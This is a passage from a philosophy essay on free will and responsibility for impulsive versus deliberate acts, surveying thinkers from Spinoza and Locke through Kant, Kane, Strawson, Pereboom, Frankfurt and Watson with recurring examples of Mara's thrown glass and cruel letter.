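Baruch Spinoza was as thorough a determinist as Hobbes, but he thought passion makes people unfree. In the *Ethics* (1677) he calls our lack of power to govern our emotions "bondage". He calls a thing free if it acts from the necessity of its own nature alone. Only God fully meets this standard, but people come closer to it the more their acts follow from their own understanding. When a passion moves them, outside things partly cause what they do. An angry child believes he freely wants revenge, and a drunk believes he speaks by a free decision, because each knows what he wants but not what makes him want it.

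Spinoza thought some emotions arise from understanding, so he did not condemn them all. He also argued that reason could lead us to do anything a passion leads us to do. A wise man in Tom's place would save the child without needing pity to move him. Mara acts no more freely with her letter than with her glass, because hatred is a passion however calmly she expresses it. Like Socrates, Spinoza separates wise acts from all others, and a slow act can still be unwise.

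Spinoza did not equate this bondage with guilt. He wrote to Henry Oldenburg that a man who goes mad from a dog's bite is excusable, yet other people may rightly kill him. He treated someone who cannot govern his desires in much the same way. For Spinoza, people become freer as they become wiser, but he did not offer this freedom as the control that makes blame fitting. Many people who say that passion enslaves us do not notice the difference.

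### Locke's power to suspend desire

John Locke started from a position close to Hobbes's. In *An Essay*, Book II, Chapter XXI, Locke says that a person is free so far as she has the power to do something or not, depending on which she prefers. On this definition, an act can be voluntary without being free. Suppose someone carries a sleeping man into a room where there is a friend he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes and is glad to stay. He stays voluntarily, but he is not free, because he could not leave if he wanted to.

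Locke first thought that people always will whatever seems the greatest good. In the second edition of the *Essay*, in 1694, he argued instead that the will is determined by "uneasiness", the discomfort of wanting something one lacks. His example is a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and his money. Between bouts he admits that these matter far more than wine and the chatter of his companions, and he resolves to stop. But at the usual hour he misses the wine and the company, and this present uneasiness sends him back to the tavern. A distant good has no such effect on him until he thinks about it enough to feel uneasy without it.

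Locke adds that Mara need not simply act on her strongest discomfort, because in most cases the mind can put off satisfying a desire while it examines the desire's object and weighs it against others. He calls this power "the source of all liberty", and he traces people's mistakes and faults to their frequent failure to use it, or to use it well. He also uses it to justify punishment. A man always wills what he judges good at the time, but that judgment does not excuse him if he reached it by "a too hasty choice of his own making", since he could have suspended his choice and looked more carefully.

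This is the first clear statement of the capacity requirement, although Aquinas had come near it in saying that a person can drive a passion away. Locke asks whether Mara was able to pause, not whether she did. He allows that sometimes she might not be able to, as when the pain of the rack, or a violent passion such as love or anger, leaves her no liberty of thought. God will then judge her as a merciful father who knows what was in her power. But Locke warns people not to claim, as a general excuse, that they cannot govern their passions, because a man who keeps his temper in front of a prince can keep it in private too. The example of the prince serves the same purpose as that of the baby in her cousin's lap. Had Mara's employer been at the table, she might well have put the glass down.

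It is uncertain whether Locke considered the power to suspend a condition of freedom. Leisinger (2022), in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*, argues that he did. On what Leisinger calls the standard interpretation, liberty is just the power to act or not as one wills, and does not require suspension. Locke's phrase about the source of all liberty supports Leisinger, though Locke's opening definition does not mention suspension.

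Another difficulty is that suspending a desire is an act, so something must move a person to do it. If uneasiness moves the will, Mara will pause only if something makes her uneasy about throwing the glass. Locke says that the most pressing uneasiness determines the will "for the most part, but not always", and he does not explain the exceptions very well. A compatibilist can accept that pausing requires a motive, and say that Mara was able to pause if she would have done so had the thought of injuring her cousin troubled her more. An incompatibilist will ask whether she could have paused with everything in her mind just as it was.

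### Hume on reason and hasty acts

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume attacked the idea that reason and passion compete for control of what we do. He argued that we use reason to learn how ideas are related and what causes what, and that neither kind of knowledge moves anyone who doesn't already care about the result. Mara knows that a letter will hurt her cousin, but this gives her a motive to write it only because she wants to hurt him. Only a contrary motive can oppose a passion, so reason alone can't resist one either. When people say that reason has won, a calm passion, such as concern for one's future, has usually overcome a violent one. They mistake the calm passion for reason because they hardly feel it.

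If Hume is right, passion lies behind the letter as much as the glass, and nobody ever acts from reason alone. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the true self is pure reason. It is less of a problem for the exercise requirement, because Hume believed in both deliberation and self-control. He thought that deliberation shows us how to get what we care about, and that self-control, which he called strength of mind, consists in calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

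Hume also explained why people blame hasty wrongs less than deliberate ones. Acts are brief, he says, and they reflect on a person only if they come from something lasting in her character. A hasty temper does last, but it "operates only by intervals, and infects not the whole character." So the glass shows that Mara has a temper, while the letter seems to show something that is always present in her. Hume does not mention control here, and his explanation would hold even if she could have stopped herself equally easily both times.

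We can test Hume's account by changing the story. Suppose Mara has thrown something at every family dinner for ten years. Her temper now shows often, so Hume's account implies that she deserves more blame than a woman who has done it once. That seems right, unless the record makes us suspect that she can't help it. Now suppose instead that Mara is kind, and the letter is the only cruel thing she has ever done or will ever do. It reveals no lasting malice, so Hume ought to be at least as lenient about it as he is about the glass. Most people would still blame her more for the letter, because she had a week to tear it up and went on with it each day.

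Hume could answer that malice which lasts a week is more durable than a flash of temper. That is true, but one bad week doesn't amount to a character. His explanation is probably right about what we learn about Mara as a person from her actions. But the greater blame for the letter seems to depend more on how many chances she had to stop, and therefore on control.

### Kant on autonomy and anger

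Unlike Hume, Immanuel Kant argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that reason can move us by itself, through a moral law that we give ourselves, which requires us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. *Perfect Freedom* (Brink, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of practical freedom in the *Groundwork*. Someone has negative freedom if her desires do not force her to act regardless of what she judges she ought to do. She has positive freedom, or autonomy, if practical reason actually determines her will. Kant also says that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same.

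In his late works, the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) and the *Anthropology* (1798), Kant distinguishes affects from passions. An affect, such as anger, is a feeling that comes before reflection and makes it harder or impossible. A passion, in his narrower sense of the word, is a desire that has settled into a lasting inclination, such as hatred. He compares an affect to water breaking through a dam, and a passion to a river digging ever deeper into its bed.

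Kant says that an affect shows a lack of virtue, but that it is childish and weak and can exist alongside the best will. He thinks passion is worse because it is calm enough for a person to brood on it and form principles from it. If the passion is directed at something wrong, she makes the evil part of her principles. This fits Mara better than Hume's explanation does. Her letter is worse than her glass because she had time to make hurting her cousin her policy, even if she never did such a thing again. For Kant, then, deliberation can make a wrong act worse.

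Kant gives his best-known example about irresistible desire in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A man says that he cannot resist his lust when the opportunity arises. Kant asks whether he would still give in if he were to be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows outside the house. He obviously would not. Kant then supposes that the man's prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to.

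Like the test of Locke's prince, the first half shows that a strong enough fear would stop the man, but not that he could have stopped without it. Kant meant the second half to fill this gap, since there the man must overcome his strongest desire for the sake of duty alone. But this relies on the man's confidence that he can do whatever he ought to do, and people are sometimes wrong about what they can do. Neither half deals with how fast someone acts. The threat of the gallows would very likely have stopped Mara at the dinner table, but only if she had time to notice it.

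### Sidgwick's objection and the Kantian reply

Suppose that Mara's letter comes from settled hatred and is vicious in the strict sense. Kant wants to hold her fully responsible for it, but practical reason did not determine her will when she wrote it, so by the standard of autonomy she did not write it freely. Brink notes that Karl Leonhard Reinhold raised this problem in 1792. Henry Sidgwick stated it most clearly in 1888.

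Sidgwick, in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will*, argues that Kant used the word "freedom" for two things. One is "Good" or "Rational" freedom, which a person has to the extent that she acts rationally. The other is "Neutral" or "Moral" freedom, the power to choose between good and evil, which she shows just as much when she chooses evil. Sidgwick does not object to the first use in itself, since he says people speak of slaves of passion but never of slaves of reason. But if a person is free to the extent that she acts rationally, she cannot also freely choose, in the same sense, to act irrationally.

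Sidgwick shows that Kant needed both senses of freedom. When Kant explains how we can obey the moral law without help from inclination, he identifies freedom with the independence of reason. But when he explains why a thief is responsible, he says the thief could have chosen not to steal. For Kant, earlier causes made the theft necessary in the world of appearances, but the thief's character as a whole results from a free choice by the self as it is in itself, outside time. That self can freely choose to be a scoundrel or a saint.

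This is a serious objection to the whole tradition about passion, because that tradition relies on the same ambiguity. It starts from the fact that we feel more in command of ourselves when we follow reason, and concludes that we are not responsible when we don't. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, points out that people knowingly choose revenge over their reputation, or indulgence over their health. We may call them slaves of their desires, but we must admit that the slavery is "self-chosen". The letter is a good example. Mara's throw is a less certain one, since she may not have known that she was choosing against her own interests.

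Kant's later works provide the basis for a reply. In them he separates *Wille*, the will as the source of the moral law, from *Willkür*, the power to choose whether to follow that law. In his lectures on Kant, T. H. Green, a British philosopher of Sidgwick's generation, revised the view in a similar way. According to Brink, Green thought that responsibility requires only the capacity to be guided by practical reason, which good and bad people have equally. Brink agrees, and adds that if responsibility depended on using the capacity properly, every wrong act would be excused.

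The reply removes the contradiction. Mara can write the letter freely because she had the capacity to see that it was wrong and to stop. But the reply accepts Sidgwick's distinction, and he had warned that Kantians who made this correction would have to change more than their wording. They can no longer say that a person who obeys the moral law is free while one who yields to passion is controlled by outside nature, at least if they mean the freedom that responsibility requires. Green kept rational freedom as a separate ideal, which people reach by using the capacity well. Brink ties each kind of freedom to a different attitude, holding that we owe respect to anyone who has the capacity and esteem to those who use it well.

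Kant himself did not go that far. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he refuses to define freedom as the power to choose for or against the law, and says that the possibility of departing from the law is an inability. Susan Wolf later defended a related asymmetry between good and bad acts. If Kant is right, it is still hard to see why Mara deserves blame for what she was unable to do well.

Green's version avoids that problem but changes what we need to know about Mara. Kant placed the free choice outside time, so he could hold that even a man who seems wicked from birth is, in the words Sidgwick quotes, "just as responsible as any other man". On that view, the speed of an act cannot affect whether it is free. Green rejected the timeless choice, and without it the capacity to follow reason is an ordinary human ability. Anger might weaken that ability or remove it for a second or two, and we cannot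 learn from a definition of freedom whether it did so to Mara.

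## Incompatibilist answers since 1951

Incompatibilists think free will requires more than an ordinary ability to follow reason. Most hold that a person chooses freely only if she could have chosen otherwise even with her character, her mood and everything else in the past exactly the same. Incompatibilists are a minority among philosophers. In a 2009 survey that Peter van Inwagen cites in *Thinking about Free Will*, 59% of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 14% libertarianism, and 12% the view that there is no free will.

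Incompatibilists also disagree among themselves about impulse. Some libertarians think impulsive acts are almost never free, while Helen Steward thinks many animals have free agency without reflecting. The sceptics think Mara's letter was no freer than her throw.

### Campbell on moral effort

C. A. Campbell was a libertarian when many philosophers thought compatibilists had dissolved the problem of free will. The compatibilist Moritz Schlick held that people are responsible when punishment could improve their motives. In *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, Campbell (1951) replied that punishing a dog for stealing the chops may well improve its motives, yet nobody thinks the dog morally responsible. He added that we also blame the dead, whose motives nobody can improve.

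G. E. Moore had suggested that "he could have acted otherwise" may mean only that he would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to. Campbell pointed out that a liar can nearly always tell the truth if he chooses to, and that we still want to know whether he could have made that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Luke, an agoraphobic who cannot bring himself to choose to go outside. Perhaps Luke would go out if he chose to, but this doesn't make him free to go.

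In a later lecture, *Has the Self ‘Free Will’?*, Campbell argued that an act is free only if the agent is its sole author and could have chosen otherwise. Heredity and upbringing give people their desires and characters, so most choices fail the first condition. He thought one kind of choice meets both conditions. When a person's strongest desire conflicts with what she believes she ought to do, she decides whether to make the effort to resist it. He argued that her character can't determine this decision, because her strongest desire expresses her character and she is deciding whether to oppose it.

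This lets him explain why we make allowances for people. A heavy drinker and a moderate drinker may both think they should refuse another glass, but the heavy drinker needs far more effort to refuse it. If he makes the same effort as the moderate drinker and fails, he deserves as much credit.

Campbell thought that such conflicts are fairly rare, and that people otherwise do what their characters incline them to do, without exercising free will. So Tom did not exercise free will when he saved the child, because he wanted to do what he ought to do. If Mara had no thought of duty in the second before she threw the glass, she did not exercise it either. But if it crossed her mind that she must not throw it, she could have made the effort to resist, and she threw it freely. If she calmly thinks that sending the letter is best, she has no temptation to resist and so does not send it freely. Any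 blame must then fall on the earlier acts that made her so spiteful.

Campbell's account therefore gives little support to the claim that free choices are rational and controlled. A person needs some sense of duty to be free, but she need not deliberate calmly or at length, and she is just as free when she gives in to temptation as when she resists it. Campbell's teacher had taught him the Kantian doctrine that the free will is the rational will. He gave it up for much the same reason as Sidgwick, because it would mean that no wrongdoer was to blame.

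His evidence for this freedom is introspective. He says that nobody who is being tempted can help believing that she could decide either way. He admits that such a belief may be false, but answers that a determinist who does not dispel it has only shown that we must deny in theory what we assume in practice. That would be awkward for the determinist, but it wouldn't show that the effort has no causes. It is also odd to suppose that heredity affects how strongly people are tempted but not how much effort they make.

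### Van Inwagen on how rarely we are free

Van Inwagen is best known for the Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. We have no say over either, so we have no say over their consequences. One version of the argument relies on a rule he calls Beta. Under this rule, if nobody has any choice about whether p is true, and nobody has any choice about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has any choice about whether q is true.

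In "When Is the Will Free?" (1989), Peter van Inwagen argued that anyone who accepts Beta should accept a similar rule about what one person can do at one time, and that this rule leaves us with very little freedom even if determinism is false. In "When the Will Is Free" (1992), Fischer and Ravizza set out his reasoning about a man who answers a ringing telephone without stopping to think.

1. When the phone rings, the man has no choice about the fact that he has no reason to leave it or to deliberate about answering.
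2. He has no choice about the fact that, if he has no such reason, he will answer it.
3. So he will answer it, and he has no choice about doing so.

Van Inwagen made the same argument about acts that a person strongly wants to do and has no desire to avoid. He also applied it to acts that she thinks morally indefensible, and concluded that she is unable to do them. That leaves cases where she can't see what to do. She may want two things about equally, feel torn between duty and inclination, or have to choose between values she cannot compare. He concluded that an act is free only if it results from deliberation in which the agent found no obvious answer.

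This is stricter than the exercise requirement. Mara's throw was not free, since she did not deliberate, and neither was Tom's rescue. Even after a week of careful thought, Mara did not send the letter freely if her reasons came to seem decisive to her. Someone who reasons to a clear conclusion can no more reject it than the man can leave his phone ringing. Van Inwagen therefore denies that impulsive acts are free, but he does not think rational control makes an act free. The compatibilist philosopher Daniel Dennett thanked him for a lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism, meaning that van Inwagen had shown the view to be absurd.

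To avoid excusing almost everyone, van Inwagen traces responsibility back to earlier free choices. A drunk driver who can't swerve in time is responsible for the death he causes, because he could earlier have avoided being in that state. Van Inwagen extends this to a middle-aged politician who can no longer refuse a bribe. If the politician made himself corrupt through free choices in his youth, he is responsible for the deaths of four children in a building that broke the fire code because its owner had bribed him. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), van Inwagen still defends the principle behind this, that nobody is responsible for what she has done unless she was able to act otherwise on some occasion.

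Fischer and Ravizza challenge premise 2. Even if nobody can do something without any desire to do it, a person who lacks the desire may still be able to do it, because she may be able to acquire the desire. Similarly, nobody can sit and stand at once, yet a man who is sitting can usually stand up. In one of van Inwagen's examples, Nightingale is longing for a phone call and has no wish to ignore it. Fischer and Ravizza reply that he could still wonder whether he is free to let the phone ring, and wait for five rings to prove that he is.

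They also doubt that people cannot do what they think is indefensible. Augustine says in his *Confessions* that he stole pears as a boy because it was wrong, and Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov murders an old woman largely to find out whether he dares.

Van Inwagen says he has never seen any force in his critics' arguments. He could reply here that Nightingale has no reason to start wondering about his freedom either, so by the same rule he can't start. To answer this, Fischer and Ravizza need Nightingale to be able to summon the doubt without already having a reason to, and they think it very implausible that people generally lack this power. They require only that a person can form the new desire in the time available. It seems right that people can do this while a phone rings for ten seconds. This is less clear for Mara, who had about a second, though she had a week to form a desire not to send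 the letter.

Fischer and Ravizza's objection to tracing seems stronger. Betty grew up in a patriotic small town, and her loyalty to her country has never conflicted with anything else she wanted. When a foreign agent asks her to betray it, she refuses at once. Van Inwagen must say that she was unable to accept, and they point out that he can't trace her refusal to an earlier free choice about patriotism, because she never made one. If he answers that she must have faced many small conflicts that she has forgotten, then free choices are less rare than he claims. Similarly, if Tom grew up in a kind family and has never been tempted to neglect a child, van Inwagen has to say that he deserves no credit for the rescue, which is hard to believe.

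### Kane's businesswoman

Robert Kane also thought that free will depends on inner conflict. He developed his theory in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) and later summarised it in *New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*. To be ultimately responsible for an act, he says, a person must be partly responsible for anything sufficient to explain it. When Martin Luther broke with Rome, he said that he could do no other. If he was right, he was ultimately responsible only because his earlier choices had helped to make him that sort of man. But those choices can't all have had sufficient explanations in still earlier ones, or the series would never end. Some must have had no sufficient cause or motive, and Kane calls these self-forming actions.

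In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being assaulted in an alley. She is torn between stopping to call for help, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. Kane supposes that she makes two efforts at once, one toward each choice, through two connected networks of neurons in her brain. Each network disturbs the other with a kind of noise, so nothing determines which network will reach the threshold at which she chooses.

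Kane compares the businesswoman to someone doing a difficult sum in a noisy room. It may be undetermined whether that person will solve it, but if they do, they solve it by their own effort. The businesswoman is in effect attempting two sums, so whichever way she chooses, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, and does it for reasons she accepts. Kane therefore thinks she is responsible either way. He claims only that she feels torn, not that she is aware of making two efforts. He also accepts that only scientific research can establish whether brains contain indeterminism of the right kind.

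The woman in Kane's example chooses in a hurry and is probably upset. Kane says that a self-forming choice must be rational whichever way it goes, meaning that the agent has reasons for what she does and acts on them. He does not require her to be calm, and he holds that her choice is free partly because she can't control her motives.

Another of Kane's examples closely resembles Mara's throw. A husband arguing with his wife brings his arm down on her favourite glass table, and an undetermined event in his nerves makes it uncertain whether the table will break. Kane says that if it breaks, the husband would be foolish to tell her that chance did it. But he is not torn as the businesswoman is, so breaking the table isn't a self-forming action. He acts from a will that is already set, and his ultimate responsibility depends on how he came to have it. The same is true of Mara's throw, and of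 her letter if she never wavered.

### The luck objection

Suppose two businesswomen are alike down to the last neuron until the moment of choice, when one stops to help and the other goes to her meeting. Nothing about either of them explains the difference, so it seems to be luck that one acted well and the other badly. Seth Shabo argues similarly in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish the undetermined acts they call free from the results of an openly random process.

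Kane answers that "luck" suggests something beyond the agent's control, whereas "undetermined" means only that earlier causes did not make the outcome inevitable. In his example, three assassins each shoot and kill a prime minister. The arms of two of them wavered unpredictably, so one had a 50% chance of success and the other 80%, while the third was certain to succeed. Kane thinks it would be absurd to match their sentences to these odds and give them fifty, eighty and a hundred years. All three did what they were trying to do, and chance was only an obstacle that two of them had to overcome.

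The example shows that indeterminism need not remove responsibility. But each assassin had already decided to kill, and chance affected only whether he hit his target. In the businesswoman's case, chance affects which of her aims prevails, and that is what we praise or blame her for. Kane says she was trying both to help and to get to her meeting. If that is why she is responsible for helping, it is hard to see why a woman who goes on to her meeting deserves no credit for having tried equally hard to help.

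Neil Campbell reports that other critics find it incoherent to try to do two incompatible things at once. Neil Levy objects that Kane makes people responsible for too much, since on Kane's view they are responsible for what they try to do as well as for what they do. Kane replies that it is reasonable to make both efforts when both aims matter to us and we want to give each a chance. He concedes that a self-forming choice is somewhat arbitrary, since the woman can't say that her reasons were conclusive. He compares her to a novelist deciding what an unfinished character will do next.

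That is an attractive description of what such a choice feels like, but it doesn't answer the objection. The novelist controls which way the story goes. If the woman has that kind of control over her choice, it must consist of more than two efforts and some noise. Kane did not want to add anything else, because he wanted a theory that fits natural science. If the luck objection succeeds, it also affects every settled act he traces back to such choices.

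### Steward on animals that settle what they do

Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), rejects the idea that freedom belongs only to rare moments of moral struggle. She holds that to act is to settle the still-open matter of whether and how one's body will move. A creature can do this only if it has a two-way power, the power to make a movement or refrain from it. If determinism were true, the past and the laws of nature would have settled every movement long before the creature existed, and nothing would ever act. So Steward thinks determinism is incompatible with agency itself, not just with moral responsibility.

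Steward thinks many animals have this power. A cat watching a bird settles when to spring, though it has never reflected on its reasons. People use the same power when they fidget, scratch an itch, or answer a phone automatically. Van Inwagen denied that answering the phone this way is free, because the person has no reason to do anything else. Steward discusses a similar worry about Joe, who has every reason to move in with his girlfriend and no reason not to. If he could decide against it while having exactly the same thoughts, that seems like chance rather than freedom. She answers that Joe only needs to have been able not to make the decision at that moment. He doesn't need the power to decide on something he sees no point in.

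On this account, Mara probably threw the glass freely. She aimed it at a man rather than moving by reflex, and she could have kept her arm still, or at least not thrown at that moment. Tom's leap was also free. If Steward is right about animals, free action requires neither deliberation nor even the capacity to reflect on reasons. This seriously challenges premise 2 of the argument about emotion and impulse, because a cat is the source of its movements but has no rational self.

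However, nobody blames the cat for attacking the bird. Steward is mainly concerned with what it takes to act, and moral responsibility takes more. Like Aristotle's account of voluntary action, hers leaves open what Mara has that the cat lacks. The obvious answer is that Mara can understand that injuring people is wrong and can act on that understanding. This answer makes a kind of rationality necessary for responsibility, but only as a capacity that Mara need not have used. The dinner remains a problem, because Mara may have been able to hold her arm still, as a cat can stay crouched, but unable at that moment to do so for the reason that throwing was wrong.

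### Strawson's regress

Free-will sceptics think none of these powers is enough. In "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson gave an argument that does not depend on whether determinism is true.

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally: her character, desires and values.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for the act, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in the respects that led to it.
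3. To be ultimately responsible for how she is, she must have deliberately made herself that way.
4. She could have done that only by acting on desires and values she already had, and she must be ultimately responsible for those too.
5. The same is true of those earlier desires and values, and so on without end. Nobody can have made an infinite series of such choices.
6. So nobody is ultimately responsible for anything she does.

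Strawson uses "ultimate responsibility" to mean the kind that could make it just to punish some people in hell and reward others in heaven. Kane accepts much of Strawson's argument, and designed his self-forming actions to stop the regress. He denies step 4 because he thinks the businesswoman helps to form her values as she chooses, without having settled beforehand which of them should win. Strawson answers that if nothing about her settled which value won, the outcome was luck. The luck argument against Kane is therefore also a defence of step 4.

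Compatibilists usually reject step 2. In "The Cards That Are Dealt You" (2006), John Martin Fischer argued that the demand for total control is a fantasy. Everything people do depends on things they did not bring about, such as the sun continuing to shine, and we don't usually conclude from this that they lack control. Fischer is right that having control never requires controlling everything. Strawson can still argue that a person's values are different from the sun, because her values explain why she did wrong and another person in the same situation did not.

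Steps 1 to 6 apply to the letter as much as to the glass. Mara threw the glass because she has a quick temper and hates being insulted, and she wrote the letter because she bears grudges. She did not create either trait from nothing. Strawson limits the argument to acts done for reasons, and her reason for both was what her cousin had said. Her week of deliberation does not exempt the letter, since she had to deliberate with the values she already had.

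### Pereboom's manipulated killer

Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher, developed his manipulation argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and revised it in 2014. In each of four cases, a man called Plum decides to kill someone called White for selfish reasons. Plum approves of his motive, isn't acting on an irresistible desire, and would have acted differently given sufficiently different reasons, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually propose.

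In the first case, neuroscientists induce Plum's selfish reasoning by remote control shortly before he decides. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, his community gave him the same character through strict training when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum does not deserve blame in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, because in every case causes beyond his control determine what he does. If that is right, the ordinary man doesn't deserve blame either.

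Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, suggested in 2008 that we should reason in the opposite direction. We don't know at the start that the ordinary man is blameless, so if the cases are alike, perhaps even the first Plum is responsible. This conclusion is uncomfortable, although the discomfort may come from how strange the first case is. Most people more readily excuse a man whom scientists control from a distance than one who had a bad upbringing. A compatibilist could also look for a relevant difference between those two.

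The argument applies most directly to the letter, because Plum also deliberates. Suppose the neuroscientists had given Mara a slow, calculating spite that made her write it. It would be strange to say that she deserved blame for the letter, but would have been innocent if they had instead given her a hot temper that made her throw the glass. If manipulation excuses an agent who reasons carefully, careful reasoning can't be what makes people responsible. Pereboom would still have us respond to both acts, but he would replace deserved blame with responses that look to the future.

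He also thinks that theories of undetermined choice like Kane's fail, because nothing about the agent settles which choice she makes. An agent who caused her choices directly, without earlier events determining how, could be responsible in his view, but he thinks our best physical theories give us little reason to believe that such agents exist.

### Sapolsky and the biology of effort

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, reached a similar conclusion from biology in *Determined* (2023). He traces behaviour backwards, from the neurons that fired a second earlier to the hormones of the previous hours and days, and then to adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes and the culture of a person's ancestors. He finds no stage at which a person makes a choice that this history did not produce. He challenges believers in free will to show him a neuron that fires independently of everything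 that came before. He also argues that chaos and quantum physics don't support free will, because chaotic systems can be unpredictable and still determined, while random events in the brain would not give anyone control.

Many people accept that we do not choose our talents or temptations, but still think that how hard we try is up to us. Sapolsky replies that trying depends on the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead that helps people do the harder thing, and that genes, childhood stress, hunger and tiredness all affect how well it works. This evidence makes it very difficult to believe, as Campbell did, that effort depends on the self alone. But it does not show that people can't make an effort, or that they never fail to make one they could have made.

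The philosopher Adam Piovarchy, writing in The Conversation in 2023, objected that Sapolsky treats the question as purely scientific. Before science can show that nobody has free will, we need to know what free will is and how it relates to moral responsibility, and these are philosophical questions. Compatibilists can accept every cause Sapolsky describes. They never claimed that a free choice comes from neurons with no history, so he can't refute them by showing there are no such neurons.

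Piovarchy's objection seems correct. Sapolsky needs an argument that a choice with a complete causal history can't be free, and his biology doesn't supply one. Strawson's and Pereboom's arguments might, but they don't rely on facts about hormones or the prefrontal cortex. Those facts might be more useful for showing how much anger briefly weakened Mara's ability to stop herself, if it did. That would matter to a compatibilist deciding whether to blame her less for the glass than for the letter. On Sapolsky's view, it can't affect what she deserves, because the brain that let her calmly write the letter has a causal history too.

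## Desires one does not endorse, and weakness of will, 1970 to 2003

Hobbes thought only obstacles outside a person could make her unfree. In the 1970s, the American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson argued that a person's own desires can also make her unfree. They thought this held whether or not determinism is true.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have a first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them, but have no wish to take the drug. More often, someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person her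 will, and he calls a desire about which desire should be her will a second-order volition.

Animals and small children have no second-order volitions. They follow whichever desire is strongest and do not care which it is. Frankfurt calls such a creature a wanton. He compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always fights it, but always loses. He can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, because he has sided with his desire to abstain. The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to abstain, but he does not care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving.

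Frankfurt thinks none of the three has freedom of the will, which he defines as being free to have the will one wants. Even the willing addict would take the drug whether or not he approved of wanting it. Yet he takes it freely, and may be responsible for taking it, because his craving moves him partly because he wants it to. So responsibility does not require what Frankfurt calls freedom of the will. Most philosophers use "free will" to mean something closer to what he calls acting freely.

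This is a new answer to the question of who the agent is. Frankfurt accepts that only a rational creature can step back from its desires and judge them, but he says that being a person is essentially a matter of will, not reason. A wanton may deliberate skilfully about how to get his drug. People can also have the will they want without deliberating. Some are moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or any effort of self-control. If Tom wants concern for a child to be the sort of thing that moves him, he is like these people and leapt freely.

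Whether Mara threw the glass freely depends on what she thinks of her anger. If she is proud of never letting an insult pass, she threw it freely. If she loathes her temper, she can say, like the unwilling addict, that something other than herself moved her arm. If she has no view about it, she acted wantonly. Frankfurt says that adults sometimes act wantonly, but he does not say whether they are to blame when they do.

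The second verdict is hard to accept, because the unwilling addict could not have resisted his craving, whereas Mara may have been able to resist her anger. Frankfurt gives a sufficient condition for acting freely, which leaves open what to say about someone who gives in to a desire she disowns but could have resisted. If disowning a desire were enough to excuse acting on it, Mara could escape blame by disapproving of her own anger.

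### The regress, and Watson's values

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. Suppose Mara wants to throw the glass and also wants not to be moved by anger. It is unclear why the second desire should be any more her own than the first. If a third-order desire supports it, the same question arises about that one, and so on. She might also be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them wins.

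Frankfurt anticipated this problem and answered that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so there is nothing further to ask. In a 1987 paper, he compared her to someone who checks a sum and stops because they are confident of the answer. They could check it again, but stopping isn't arbitrary.

Watson thought Frankfurt's original reply was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, not a desire's order, makes the desire one's own. He added that people usually commit themselves to doing something, not to having a particular desire. Frankfurt's comparison with arithmetic helps answer the charge of arbitrariness. But a sum has a right answer however confident the person checking it feels, and Frankfurt does not say what a person is right about when she is satisfied with her desires.

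Watson proposed that what matters is what a person values. He borrowed from Plato the idea that thinking something good is itself a source of motivation, separate from appetite and passion. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees no value in injuring the man, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

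On this view, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. These values and her beliefs lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. She acts freely when the considerations behind that judgment also move her to act. Watson says that when she acts unfreely, her own will stops her from getting what she most values.

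Mara is very like the squash player, except that she acted on her desire. If she places no value on hurting her cousin, she did not throw the glass freely. She may not have sent the letter freely either, even though she thought that sending it was best. Watson points out that a desire can colour someone's judgment for as long as it lasts. If Mara would have condemned the letter before the quarrel, and condemns it again a month later, a week of resentment may have produced a judgment that does not reflect her values. Tom leapt freely if his concern for children's lives both shapes his judgments and moved him to leap. If a rush of feeling would have moved him regardless of what he valued, it was only a coincidence that he did what he would have judged best.

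Frankfurt and Watson can therefore answer Aristotle, who thought that nobody could disown her angry acts without also disowning her fine ones. Neither Tom nor Mara deliberated, but Tom endorses what moved him and Mara may not. On this view, the speed of an act is irrelevant in itself.

Putting values in the place of higher-order desires raises two difficulties. First, Watson himself conceded in 1987 that a person can wholeheartedly do something she does not judge best, because it is fun or thrilling. If Mara thoroughly enjoyed throwing the glass, it seems wrong to say that her own will obstructed her. Second, a weak-willed person also acts against her values, and most people think she is to blame. Watson admitted in a footnote that his distinction did not separate weakness from compulsion.

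### Davidson's problem

To separate them, we first need to know how anyone can act against her own judgment without being compelled to. Donald Davidson's 1970 paper made this a central problem again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, he found three principles plausible, although they seem to contradict one another:

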